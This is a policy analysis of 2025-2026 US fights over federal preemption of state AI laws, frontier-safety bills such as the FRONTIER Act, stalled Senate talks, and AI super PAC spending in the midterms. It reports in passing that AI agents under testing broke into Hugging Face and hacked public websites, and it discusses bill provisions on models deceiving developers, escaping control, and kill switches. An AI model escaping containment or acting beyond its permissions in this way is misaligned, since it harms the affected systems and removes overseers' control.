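In his December 11 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), Trump argues that state-by-state regulation creates "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and is hardest on start-ups. He also says that some state laws force developers to build ideological bias into their models, and that others illegally regulate business outside the state.

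*The Coming AI Preemption War*, an analysis by the law firm Manatt, points out that an executive order can't override a state law by itself, so Trump told federal agencies to put pressure on the states. The Justice Department was to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and states on the list would lose access to certain broadband funds. Other agencies were to consider withholding grants from states that passed or enforced such laws.

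*New BEAD*, a post on the broadband consultant's blog POTs and PANs, puts the broadband money at stake at more than $20 billion. This is what remains of a $42.45 billion program after states have paid for building networks. About 160 state legislators from both parties asked the Commerce Department to release the money, according to the trade news site Telecompetitor. Withholding it would be legally doubtful. Lawfare explains that the order relies on provisions about approving and using broadband grants. Courts generally require Congress to state clearly what a state must do to receive federal money, and Congress did not mention AI laws when it created the program.

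The order's exceptions are narrower than some of its supporters believed. Trump told his advisers not to propose overriding lawful state rules on child safety, data center infrastructure or a state government's own use of AI. Those exceptions apply only to the legislation the advisers were to draft, not to the task force or the Commerce Department's list. The White House therefore did not violate the order's wording when it opposed Utah's HB 286.

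The exceptions do not include catastrophic risk, though the advisers could add other topics. The order could be used against the laws on frontier models. The Commerce Department must look for state laws that make developers disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment. California's SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, and Manatt expected it to be one of the targets. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was then to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.

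In a June 2026 commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation, Andy Jung, a lawyer at the technology policy group TechFreedom, wrote that the Justice Department was the only agency to have met its deadline. The Commerce Department had published neither its list nor its funding rules, and the FCC could not start until Commerce did. A threat can still influence a state even if it is never carried out, since a legislature that doesn't know whether its bill will be called onerous may decide not to risk the money.

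### What the litigation task force has done

The attorney general created the task force on January 9, 2026. By the March deadlines it had not sued anyone, partly because it was waiting for the Commerce Department to name targets, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

On April 9 Elon Musk's xAI sued Colorado over the state's 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and mortgage lending. The Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case on April 24, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent even unintentional differences in outcomes between races or sexes, while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to hold off on enforcing the law, and three days later the court suspended enforcement. The legislature then replaced the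 law with a narrower one.

Jung counts this as the task force's first win. He may give the task force too much credit, because Governor Jared Polis had long wanted to weaken the law. The department did not immediately answer when Axios asked whether the case was part of the task force's work (*Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). Colorado was also an unusually good target, because its AI law was the only state AI law Trump had criticized by name in his order. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported that the administration was still citing the law in July in a proposal against ideological state rules, though Colorado had already repealed it.

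The Justice Department entered another xAI case in August, a challenge to a Minnesota law that fines companies up to $500,000 if their software lets users create fake nude images of people. According to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026), the department argued that Minnesota had gone further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the industry, but it did not ask the judge to block the law.

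Neither case concerned catastrophic risk. The argument against Colorado would not help much against SB 53, which has nothing to do with race or sex. Government lawyers could argue that California is forcing companies to speak or regulating companies in other states, but those arguments are harder to win against a law that mostly requires factual safety reports. Jung also notes that a lawsuit can challenge only one law at a time, and that the department would have a harder time without a company like xAI to sue first.

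In November 2026 the Justice Department created a separate group to coordinate its cases against people and companies that misuse AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). The group does not deal with state laws.

### The proposals of March and June 2026

On March 20, the White House asked Congress to pass legislation overriding state laws that "impose undue burdens", including, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, state laws that regulate AI development. SB 53 could fit both descriptions. *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) explains that the recommendations were nonbinding and also covered child safety, free speech and workers' skills.

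Democrats complained that the framework omitted labor, privacy, transparency and civil rights, and gave states no serious role, according to *Tech* (2026), an article republished by Ted Lieu's office. In March, Speaker Johnson said, "Inaction is unacceptable." Six months later, he warned Congress not to hurry into rules for AI. The two statements are consistent if he thought removing state rules was urgent but the danger from the models was not.

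In June, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, joined by two other Republicans and two other Democrats, released a 269-page draft bill that offered states and safety advocates more in return for overriding state laws. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) would forbid states to enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The override would end after three years unless Congress renewed it. States could still regulate how people sell and use AI, apply general laws such as those against fraud, and let injured people sue under traditional state law.

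The override is narrow because few state AI laws cover development, but it would displace nearly all state rules on catastrophic risk. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office named the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as laws Congress would "federalize". State attorneys general would enforce the federal duties that replace them.

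Scalise and the House Democratic commission on AI both declined to support the draft. Valerie Foushee, a co-chair of the commission, denounced "any and all efforts" to preempt the states. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry groups objected too. Anthropic wanted courts to read any override narrowly and to resolve doubts in the states' favor. In July, Obernolte and Trahan revised their approach in the FRONTIER Act, which comes closer to a federal floor.

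### The case for one national rule

Conflicting state rules raise costs for a small company that sells hiring software, for example. One state may require a notice to applicants, another may require an annual test for bias, and a third may define the software differently. The company has to hire lawyers in each state, while a large competitor already has them.

The argument is weaker for frontier models. State laws on these models apply to only a few large companies, and New York rewrote its law to match California's. Reporting one incident to two state offices is little more than a nuisance. The June draft would thus remove the laws that conflict least and leave most of the laws on hiring, lending and chatbots in place.

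Supporters of a federal override can answer that state laws on frontier models are starting to diverge. In 2026 Illinois legislators passed SB 315, which requires independent audits as well as disclosure, according to IAPP. If other states required different auditors or tests, a developer could meet one state's rules but not another's, and a single failure could keep a model off the national market.

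A better argument for a national rule is that the danger is national. An AI-aided epidemic that began in Nevada would spread to other states, and states lack federal agencies' classified knowledge of weapons. Texans also can't vote out the California legislators whose rules affect the models Texans use. These are good reasons for Congress to write the rules, but they don't justify removing state rules before it does.

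Republicans also argue that delays at home would help China. Existing state laws pose little risk of this. California has no approval process, so a developer can publish its plan and release the model the same day. The risk would be greater if a large state required a licence, because American companies would have to wait for one while Chinese companies would not.

### The case for keeping the state laws

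Opponents of an override think Congress is too slow to be the only source of rules. Brad Carson, a former Democratic representative who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft would turn the states' minimum standards "into a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but wanted a national standard to "protect at least as much as it preempts".

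The draft does fairly well by that test in its treatment of the largest developers. They would have to publish safety plans, as California requires, and undergo independent audits, which California does not require. A supporter of SB 53 could reasonably accept the exchange. The main loss would be that states could not add stricter rules for three years, during which the models might change a great deal.

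The draft is weaker on smaller developers. It would bar states from regulating the development of any AI model, but its federal duties would apply only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue, and only for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A specialized biology model and its developer could fall below these limits. The developer would then have no federal duty to test the model for dangerous abilities before release, and no state could require it. Gavin Newsom raised a similar worry about small, specialized models when he vetoed SB 1047.

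Obernolte and Trahan also define development to cover everything a developer does before release, including deciding whether a model is safe enough. Some of the danger arises at this stage, as when agents that OpenAI was still testing broke into Hugging Face in 2026. The draft would let a state prosecute such a break-in under its ordinary hacking laws but not write special rules for how laboratories contain models during testing.

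Some supporters of federal safety rules worry more about the dispute over preemption than about its outcome. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) warned in August that the disagreement could "derail" legislation the country needs. State officials can support federal rules and still want to keep their own state's laws. In September, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to immediately set up a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

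State laws also give companies a reason to accept a federal one, since a developer that faces a growing number of state rules may agree to national safety duties to be rid of them. The ten-year ban would have removed that reason. Obernolte and Trahan's draft instead combines the override with federal duties, but its audit requirement, like the override, would expire after three years. Companies would then want Congress to renew the override, and safety advocates would want the audits renewed. The two are in separate sections of the draft, so Congress could renew one without the other.

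## The bills on catastrophic risk and who supports them

Opponents of federal preemption complain that Congress wants to remove state safety rules without having any of its own. Several members of Congress have proposed such rules. The most detailed proposals have backers in both parties, but none had become law by early December 2026.

| | Risk Evaluation Act | FRONTIER Act | Senate negotiators' proposal |
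|---|---|---|---|
| **Sponsors** | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Three Republicans and three Democrats in the House | Thune and Cruz (Republicans), Klobuchar (Democrat) |
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | The same, with more duties for larger developers | Developers of the most capable models |
| **Main duties** | Submit models to the Energy Department for testing | Publish safety information, report incidents, accept outside checks | Design models to prevent catastrophic risks |
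| **Power to block a model** | Only if the developer doesn't take part | The commerce secretary, in an emergency | The government, with a role for federal courts |
| **State law** | No override | Overridden on three subjects; a federal floor in the November revisions | Overridden for certain risks |
| **Status** | Introduced September 2025 | Introduced July 2026; revisions proposed in November | Talks stalled in September 2026; no text published |

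Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence goes further than any of these.

### Testing by the Energy Department

Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for the risk of serious incidents, including loss of control, Roll Call reported. The department runs the laboratories that maintain the country's nuclear weapons, so it already employs scientists with security clearances and owns some of the world's fastest computers.

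Developers would have to take part and give the department whatever it asked for, which could include a model's code, training data and weights (the learned numbers needed to copy it). Those who released a model without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day. The program would last seven years, and within about a year the department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. Hawley and Blumenthal also want the department to develop options for managing superintelligence, including nationalization. Hawley sponsored the bill nine months before Sanders released his plan to take half of each company.

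In their September 2026 letter asking for a vote on the bill, the two senators wrote that agents hacking into public websites had "removed lingering doubts" about the harm such agents could do, according to Solender.

### How the FRONTIER Act works

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The legislation tracker BillTrack50 lists Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana as the other Republicans. The Democrats are Trahan, Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. The even split is good evidence that support for the idea isn't limited to one party, though six members are a tiny part of the 435-member House.

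The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets its threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, nearly the same as California's SB 53. The model must contribute to the harm in one of three ways. It could help someone make or release a weapon by giving assistance that is not publicly available. It could, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it could escape the control of its developer or user.

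The duties grow with the size of the developer. Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to publish a report on each new model by the day they release it, including the results of any tests for catastrophic risk. They would also have to tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. The June draft had allowed 15 days, and *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, welcomed the shorter deadline.

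A developer would have further duties if, over the previous three years, it had taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. It would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay an outside auditor to check each year that it had done so. It would also have to register with the department and normally report every three months on the risks from models it uses internally.

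The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a private body that the department licenses. The verifier would assess whether the company's framework was good enough, while an auditor would check whether the company had followed it. This addresses the main weakness of SB 53, which doesn't require a company's framework to be good.

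Verifiers would report at least every six months. The developer would choose and pay its own verifier, which would give the verifier a reason to be lenient, but the verifier could lose its license if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. It would be almost immune from lawsuits, however, including those from people harmed by a model it had approved.

The department would have six months to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have at least a year after the first license to hire a verifier. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, compulsory verification would probably not begin before the middle of 2028.

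Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a center-right technology think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far for governing frontier AI. He likes that verifiers could change their methods as models change, which answers much of the Republican argument that early rules go out of date. In *What They're Saying*, Rep. Lori Trahan's office also gathered praise for the bill from what it called a broad coalition.

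### State laws and the November revisions

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for outside audits, incident reports and disclosure about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets of this provision.

This override is narrower than the one in the June draft, which covered AI development in general. The Washington Examiner reported that Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, had objected that the June draft traded away child safety and consumer protection laws "for nothing in return." The July text expressly leaves both subjects to the states. But its override has no end date, while the June one would have expired after three years. Press accounts that say the FRONTIER Act's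 override lasts three years refer to the earlier draft.

On November 19, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan proposed revisions that would turn the override into a federal floor, add corrective orders and create an Office of AI Security. A floor meets the main objection from other Democrats and from safety groups.

The change also removes much of what the bill offered the companies. In July Trahan had promised developers "a single, clear national standard to build on," in a statement published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. A floor can't guarantee a single standard, because any state could add to it. The revisions are Trahan's, so they are weak evidence of what Obernolte and the other Republican sponsors would accept.

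### One dangerous model under two bills

Suppose North, one of the two invented companies in the earlier example, is among the largest developers and has just used 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model. On March 1 its staff discover that the model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, giving help that no public source provides. North plans to release the model in April. Assume each bill is fully in force.

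Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, North would not have to report the discovery on its own initiative. But it would have to take part in the Energy Department's program before releasing the model. Government scientists who tested the model would probably find the same ability, and they could then warn North, other officials and Congress.

The department could not refuse permission, however, because the bill sets no safety standard that a model must meet. If North had handed over everything the department asked for, it could release the model in April even after a terrible result. An official might delay the release by asking for more material, but that is much weaker than the power to refuse it. Hawley and Blumenthal may have meant to gather evidence first and leave the question of approval to the permanent plan.

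Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, North would not have to file a 72-hour report either, because a dangerous ability that staff find in an ordinary test is not a "critical safety incident". The bill limits that term to four things: theft of a model's weights or tampering with them, actual catastrophic harm, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows increased danger.

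Officials could still learn about the danger in other ways. If North used the model internally, its next quarterly summary should cover the danger. North would also have to publish its test results by the day of release. It could black out details that would help a terrorist but would have to send the department the full version.

The verifier would probably be faster. It could ask to see North's records and systems at any time, though North would not have to tell it about the result immediately. If the verifier found out on March 8 and concluded that the planned release posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary by March 11.

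The secretary could then order North not to release the model. If he issued a provisional order on March 12, it would last until April 26 at the latest. North could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. No court could lift the provisional order except on constitutional grounds. To keep the model off the market after the provisional order expired, the secretary would need to issue a final order with written findings. The final order would last 90 days, and he could renew it on new findings. North could challenge it in federal court in Washington. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

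The weak point is that everyone except the secretary can only inform or recommend. If he thought the danger was exaggerated, neither the verifier nor California could stop the release. North might also argue that a model locked in its own data center is not an "imminent" risk, though that would become harder to argue as the release date approached.

A start-up's specialized biology model could have the same ability but fall below the computing threshold in both bills and the June draft. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its threshold but not lower it, although developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing. Franklin defends the thresholds on the grounds that they spare small innovators "unnecessary federal red tape." That is a reasonable aim for most start-ups, but it doesn't justify stopping officials from extending the rules to a small developer whose model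 is known to be dangerous.

### Whether reporting is enough

Safety advocates have complained since June that Obernolte and Trahan rely too much on disclosure. When the first draft came out, one group said it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI," Roll Call reported. Reporting a danger protects nobody unless officials can act on it, and AI agents can do a great deal of damage in 72 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace* criticizes the July bill more precisely, and argues that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events.

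Trahan replied at the Pro-Human AI Assembly in September that her bill should "just be the start." Legislators usually need information before they can write good technical rules, and a company that must publish its test results has a reason to improve them. Obernolte could add that the July bill requires reports and also lets the commerce secretary halt a model's development or release.

The advocates' criticism therefore applies better to SB 53 than to the FRONTIER Act, where it still holds for dangers that are serious but not yet imminent. A verifier could tell North to strengthen its safeguards, and North would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do. The July text doesn't require North to follow the advice, though it lets officials write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. The corrective orders in Trahan's November revisions are presumably meant to fill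 this gap.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Subramanyam found another gap in the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, the bill covers models that companies are still testing, but it has no specific rules for containing them. In *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, Kelley (2026) reported in August that Subramanyam wanted to add language on how developers contain their models. He also wanted a markup in September, in which a committee would amend the bill and vote on it.

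The bill would also make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic in June 2026 because of such a risk, the FRONTIER Act would make a similar order unenforceable. This gives companies that dislike unpredictable orders from the White House some reason to support the bill.

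### The warnings of September 2026

Congress paid more attention to these bills in September because several warnings came close together, including the Hugging Face break-in and Dario Amodei's prediction about a swarm of AI agents. Around the same time, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that their companies' products posed existential risks, according to Solender.

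Some of these warnings are better evidence than others. The break-in is a real event that investigators can examine, but it shows only that agents can escape a company's control for a while and do limited damage. Employees know things that outsiders don't, and those who criticize their employer usually have more to lose than to gain. Amodei's prediction is the most alarming and the hardest to check, and he runs a company that might benefit from rules that burden its rivals.

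Trump found the episode suspicious. In his "hoax" post of September 14, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. His venture capitalist allies believe the executives don't expect the rules to hurt them much. The other possibility is that the executives are frightened enough to accept the damage to their companies.

### The Senate talks

Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were already working on a bill before the warnings. Cruz canceled a markup planned for before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. By September 10, however, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week.

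The senators never published a text, so the proposal is known mainly from aides and a lobbyist who spoke to Reuters. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary could ask a company to prove it was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

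A duty of care could be stricter than the FRONTIER Act's standard. Verifiers under that act would check that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model will bring $200 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 billion, which is less than the benefits, so the model meets the FRONTIER standard.

If a $10 billion safeguard cut the chance of disaster to 0.1 percent, the expected loss would fall by $90 billion, nine times the safeguard's cost. A company with a duty to take reasonable steps would almost certainly have to add the safeguard, but under the FRONTIER standard it would already have done enough. However, nobody knows exactly what a duty of care requires until officials or judges apply it, whereas verifiers would examine the largest companies continually.

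The negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block the release of an unsafe model, but they had not settled how much power it would have or how the courts would be involved. Rozen reported that the bill would involve the courts if the government wanted to block a release, and that a company could challenge a decision in federal court. If the government could block a release before going to court, the model would stay off the market while the company sued. If officials first had to persuade a judge, the company might release the model before the judge ruled, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

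In return for these duties, the bill would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as using AI to design nuclear or biological weapons.

### Why the talks stalled

The first open disagreement came from Maria Cantwell, a Democrat outside the core group. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 11 that she had raised concerns on social media about how far the bill would go. Cantwell wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models for their ability to help with cyberattacks or with biological or nuclear weapons. Klobuchar also wanted developers to work with government experts on testing. Stan described the main fight as being over who runs the tests.

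The negotiators also differed on which risks to address. Cruz wrote that he was working on catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats," while Cantwell's list included cyberattacks. A law limited to Cruz's two threats would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, the event that had done most to persuade members they needed a law.

When the talks became public, the House had only one week of work left before the election and the Senate had three. On September 15 Thune said he still thought the bill was the "right approach" but wasn't sure it would get "any traction," and his deputy, John Barrasso of Wyoming, saw no solution ready for a vote. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that day.

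Everett and Gold (2026) reported on September 29 that bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety were at a standstill (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said he was frustrated by the lack of a bipartisan agreement and that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the election and the start of the new Congress.

Trump had called the danger a hoax in a post two weeks earlier, which surely made it harder for Republican senators to move quickly. But the disputes over testing had surfaced before then, and one was between Democrats who wanted different amounts of government testing. The talks might not have finished before the election even if he had said nothing.

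### Kill switches and other proposals

Some senators tried to pass bills faster by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without debate or a recorded vote if nobody objects. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to use it on September 16 for a bill requiring AI models to have a kill switch. He said a wider AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

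Kennedy's bill would give the company control of the shutdown switch, while the bill by Lieu and Moran would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Kennedy's bill would help a company that wanted to stop its model and had no quick way to do so, but it would not make an unwilling company stop.

Mark Warner of Virginia also tried to get an AI safety bill through the Senate, but a Republican objection blocked it, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, October 1, 2026). Two of Warner's other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, passed. A single senator can stop a bill this way, so the objection is weak evidence of what Republicans in general think, though it does show that a disputed bill has little chance of passing quickly.

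Democrats then released their own plans on October 7. Cantwell published a comprehensive framework for dealing with catastrophic risks. A House Democrat published draft legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Easier lawsuits, like existing liability law, would do more to prevent ordinary harms than catastrophes.

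Don Beyer has also worked with Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, on an outline for a SAFE AI Act. They have not yet agreed on the wording, so the outline commits them to less than a bill would. Maloy's involvement is still notable because the White House had opposed an AI safety bill in Utah a few months earlier.

### After the election

Most of the visible activity since November has been proposals, including Trahan's revisions and a senator's suggestion of a select committee on AI. According to Solender, Lieu had already privately proposed a bipartisan select committee to House Democratic leaders in case they won. Such a committee could bring together work that is now scattered across committees. For example, the House sent the FRONTIER Act to two of them, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. But a new committee would need months to hire staff and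 hold hearings, and select committees often can't send bills to the floor themselves.

Cruz's markup does not appear to have happened by early December, and any of these bills that Congress has not passed will lapse on January 3.

### Which disagreements follow party

The parties differ most on whether Congress should act soon. House Democrats pressed for votes in September, but Speaker Johnson would not hold them. The parties also differ on how much say the industry should have. Republican senators stressed that companies should help design any federal standard, and Thom Tillis wanted companies to begin with a kind of "Manhattan Project" for regulating themselves. Cantwell, a Democrat, told her colleagues to stop saying that the industry could do what it wanted.

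A bill's contents are hard to predict from its sponsors' parties. On testing, Hawley is closer to Cantwell than to Cruz, because both want the Energy Department or its laboratories to examine models. Obernolte and Trahan would give the job to private verifiers under the Commerce Department. Kennedy and Moran, both Republicans, disagree about who should control a kill switch. Republicans also disagree about lawsuits, since Hawley sponsored a 2025 bill with Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, to apply product liability law to AI.

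Support for letting the government block a model's release crosses party lines. Cruz wrote the SANDBOX Act to free companies from rules, yet a year later he was negotiating a bill that would let the government keep a model off the market. Democrats were offering that power to a president most of them distrust. Under the FRONTIER Act, Trump's commerce secretary would decide whether to stop a release, and Trump could dismiss the secretary. A Democrat might accept this because the secretary would have to give Congress written reasons and defend a final order in court, which officials did not clearly have to do when they acted against Anthropic in June. But those safeguards mainly restrain a secretary who stops too many models and would do little if a secretary never stopped any.

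## Campaign money and the 2026 midterm elections

AI companies, their investors and supporters of regulation spent money in 2026 to influence who would vote on AI regulation in the next Congress. Molly White, an independent researcher and critic of the technology industry, tracks this spending through federal filings. In *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026), she counted $79 million from AI-focused super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats.

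### Who paid, and what they wanted

The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The network started in August 2025 and has one arm for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. Tech Influence Watch's *Networks*, a page of White's tracker, describes it as an explicit copy of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that shares a strategist with it.

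Meta has its own committees and has concentrated on state races. It had committed about $65 million by February 2026, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that Meta funds super PACs aimed at AI policy in Texas and California, and another jointly with Google. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that more than $20 million in AI money had gone into state races by August, most of it from Meta and Google. White's $79 million figure excludes this state spending because it covers only federal races.

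The main network on the other side, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. It has a Democratic committee, Jobs and Democracy, led by Brad Carson, and a Republican one, Defending Our Values, led by the former Utah representative Chris Stewart. A third committee, also called Public First, is bipartisan. Their parent is a nonprofit, Public First Action.

An AI company also pays for much of this network. Tech Influence Watch names Anthropic as its chief funder and notes that critics think the company is promoting rules that would help its business. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. Such a gift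 can still help a campaign by paying for other work, which frees other donors' money for elections. The cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, another donor on this side, funded You Can Push Back, a super PAC that works mainly for AI regulation.

Both networks make it hard to see where all their money comes from. Neither Public First Action nor Build American AI, the nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future, has to name its donors. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) gives the group's own total at the end of June. As of July, Public First's three committees had reported raising only $9.2 million and spending $20.8 million. Reporting delays probably explain part of the gap, since super PACs must report large advertising purchases within a day or two but can name their donors weeks later. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*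 (2026), a summary of Sledge's investigation, reports that Leading the Future moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations and that a watchdog group alleges this broke disclosure rules.

Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, was the largest donor of the midterms. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) puts Musk's contributions at more than $400 million, about five times what all the AI committees spent. Musk has many political interests besides AI, so counting his money as AI spending would be misleading.

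### Which party the money helped

White found that $50.2 million of the $79 million helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans. The difference comes almost entirely from one Democratic primary in New York, where the two networks spent $21 million to $23 million for or against Alex Bores. White appears to count attacks on him as help for Democrats, because another Democrat benefited. Without that race, spending that helped Democrats was roughly $27 million to $29 million, about the same as for Republicans.

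Tech Influence Watch's figures for July 2026 show how each network divided its money, in millions of dollars:

| | For Democrats | For Republicans | Against Democrats | Against Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leading the Future** | 7.2 | 9.3 | 8.0 | 0 |
| **Public First** | 15.6 | 4.7 | 0 | 0.1 |

Each network supported candidates in both parties, which makes sense for anyone who wants a bill to get 60 votes in the Senate. In Florida's 25th District, Leading the Future backed the winner, Democrat Jared Moskowitz, and Public First backed his Republican opponent, Scott Singer, the reverse of the party split one might expect.

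By late October, groups that support the AI industry had spent more on Republicans ($18.5 million) than on Democrats ($11 million), according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). Groups skeptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and under $1 million attacking Democrats.

### Backing likely winners

A super PAC can raise its success rate by backing candidates who are going to win anyway. The winners may be grateful, and other lawmakers may come to think that the super PAC decides elections.

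Fairshake's record shows how much this practice can inflate a committee's win rate. After the midterms, a spokesman said its side had won 86 of the 93 races it entered, or 92 percent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates the races by how close forecasters expected them to be. Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. (These figures add up to 84 wins in 92 races, so White and the spokesman must have counted slightly differently.) About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to the losing side.

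In March 2026, Leading the Future spent at least $500,000 on each of three Republican House primaries, two in Texas and one in North Carolina, and its candidates won all three. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) described the seats as so Republican that the victories "all but" guaranteed OpenAI three new friends in Congress. In Massachusetts, Think Big spent more than $700,000 on Dan Koh in a Democratic primary that he led by 15 to 20 points.

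The $250 million total in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) includes $170.5 million from cryptocurrency committees, $64 million of which went into the Ohio Senate race, so it is a poor guide to how the AI committees did in close races. The table counts the AI committees separately, using race-by-race results from White and Sataua. It covers close general elections that had a clear result within two days, and includes money the committees had spent earlier on the same candidates in primaries.

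| | Races | Wins | Spent on winning side | Spent on losing side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leading the Future and an allied data center group** | 4 | 1 | $0.3 million | $5.9 million |
| **Public First** | 4 | 2 | $0.9 million | $1.8 million |
| **Alliance for a Better Future** | 4 | 0 | $0 | $2.1 million |
| **Guardrails Alliance** | 1 | 1 | $0.6 million | $0 |
| **You Can Push Back** | 1 | 1 | $1.0 million | $0 |

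The committees thus got the result they wanted in 5 of 14 cases, and nearly four fifths of the money went to losing candidates. Guardrails Alliance favors regulation. The position of Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, is less clear. It backed Mike Rogers, who wanted to slow AI down, but in its Kansas advertisement it promoted AI and warned against regulation by Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez.

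The count omits the Democratic group Tomorrow Together, which won all six races it entered, according to *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). AI skeptics also spent money against Jon Husted, who lost in Ohio, but the count leaves this out because the amount is unclear.

Even so, the results differed sharply by party. Ten of the 14 bets were meant to help a Republican, and nine of those failed. All four meant to help a Democrat succeeded. A committee's position on regulation mattered much less, since Republicans whom Public First supported lost too. The exception was Pete Ricketts, the sponsor of a chip export bill, who kept his Nebraska seat.

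### The Bores primary

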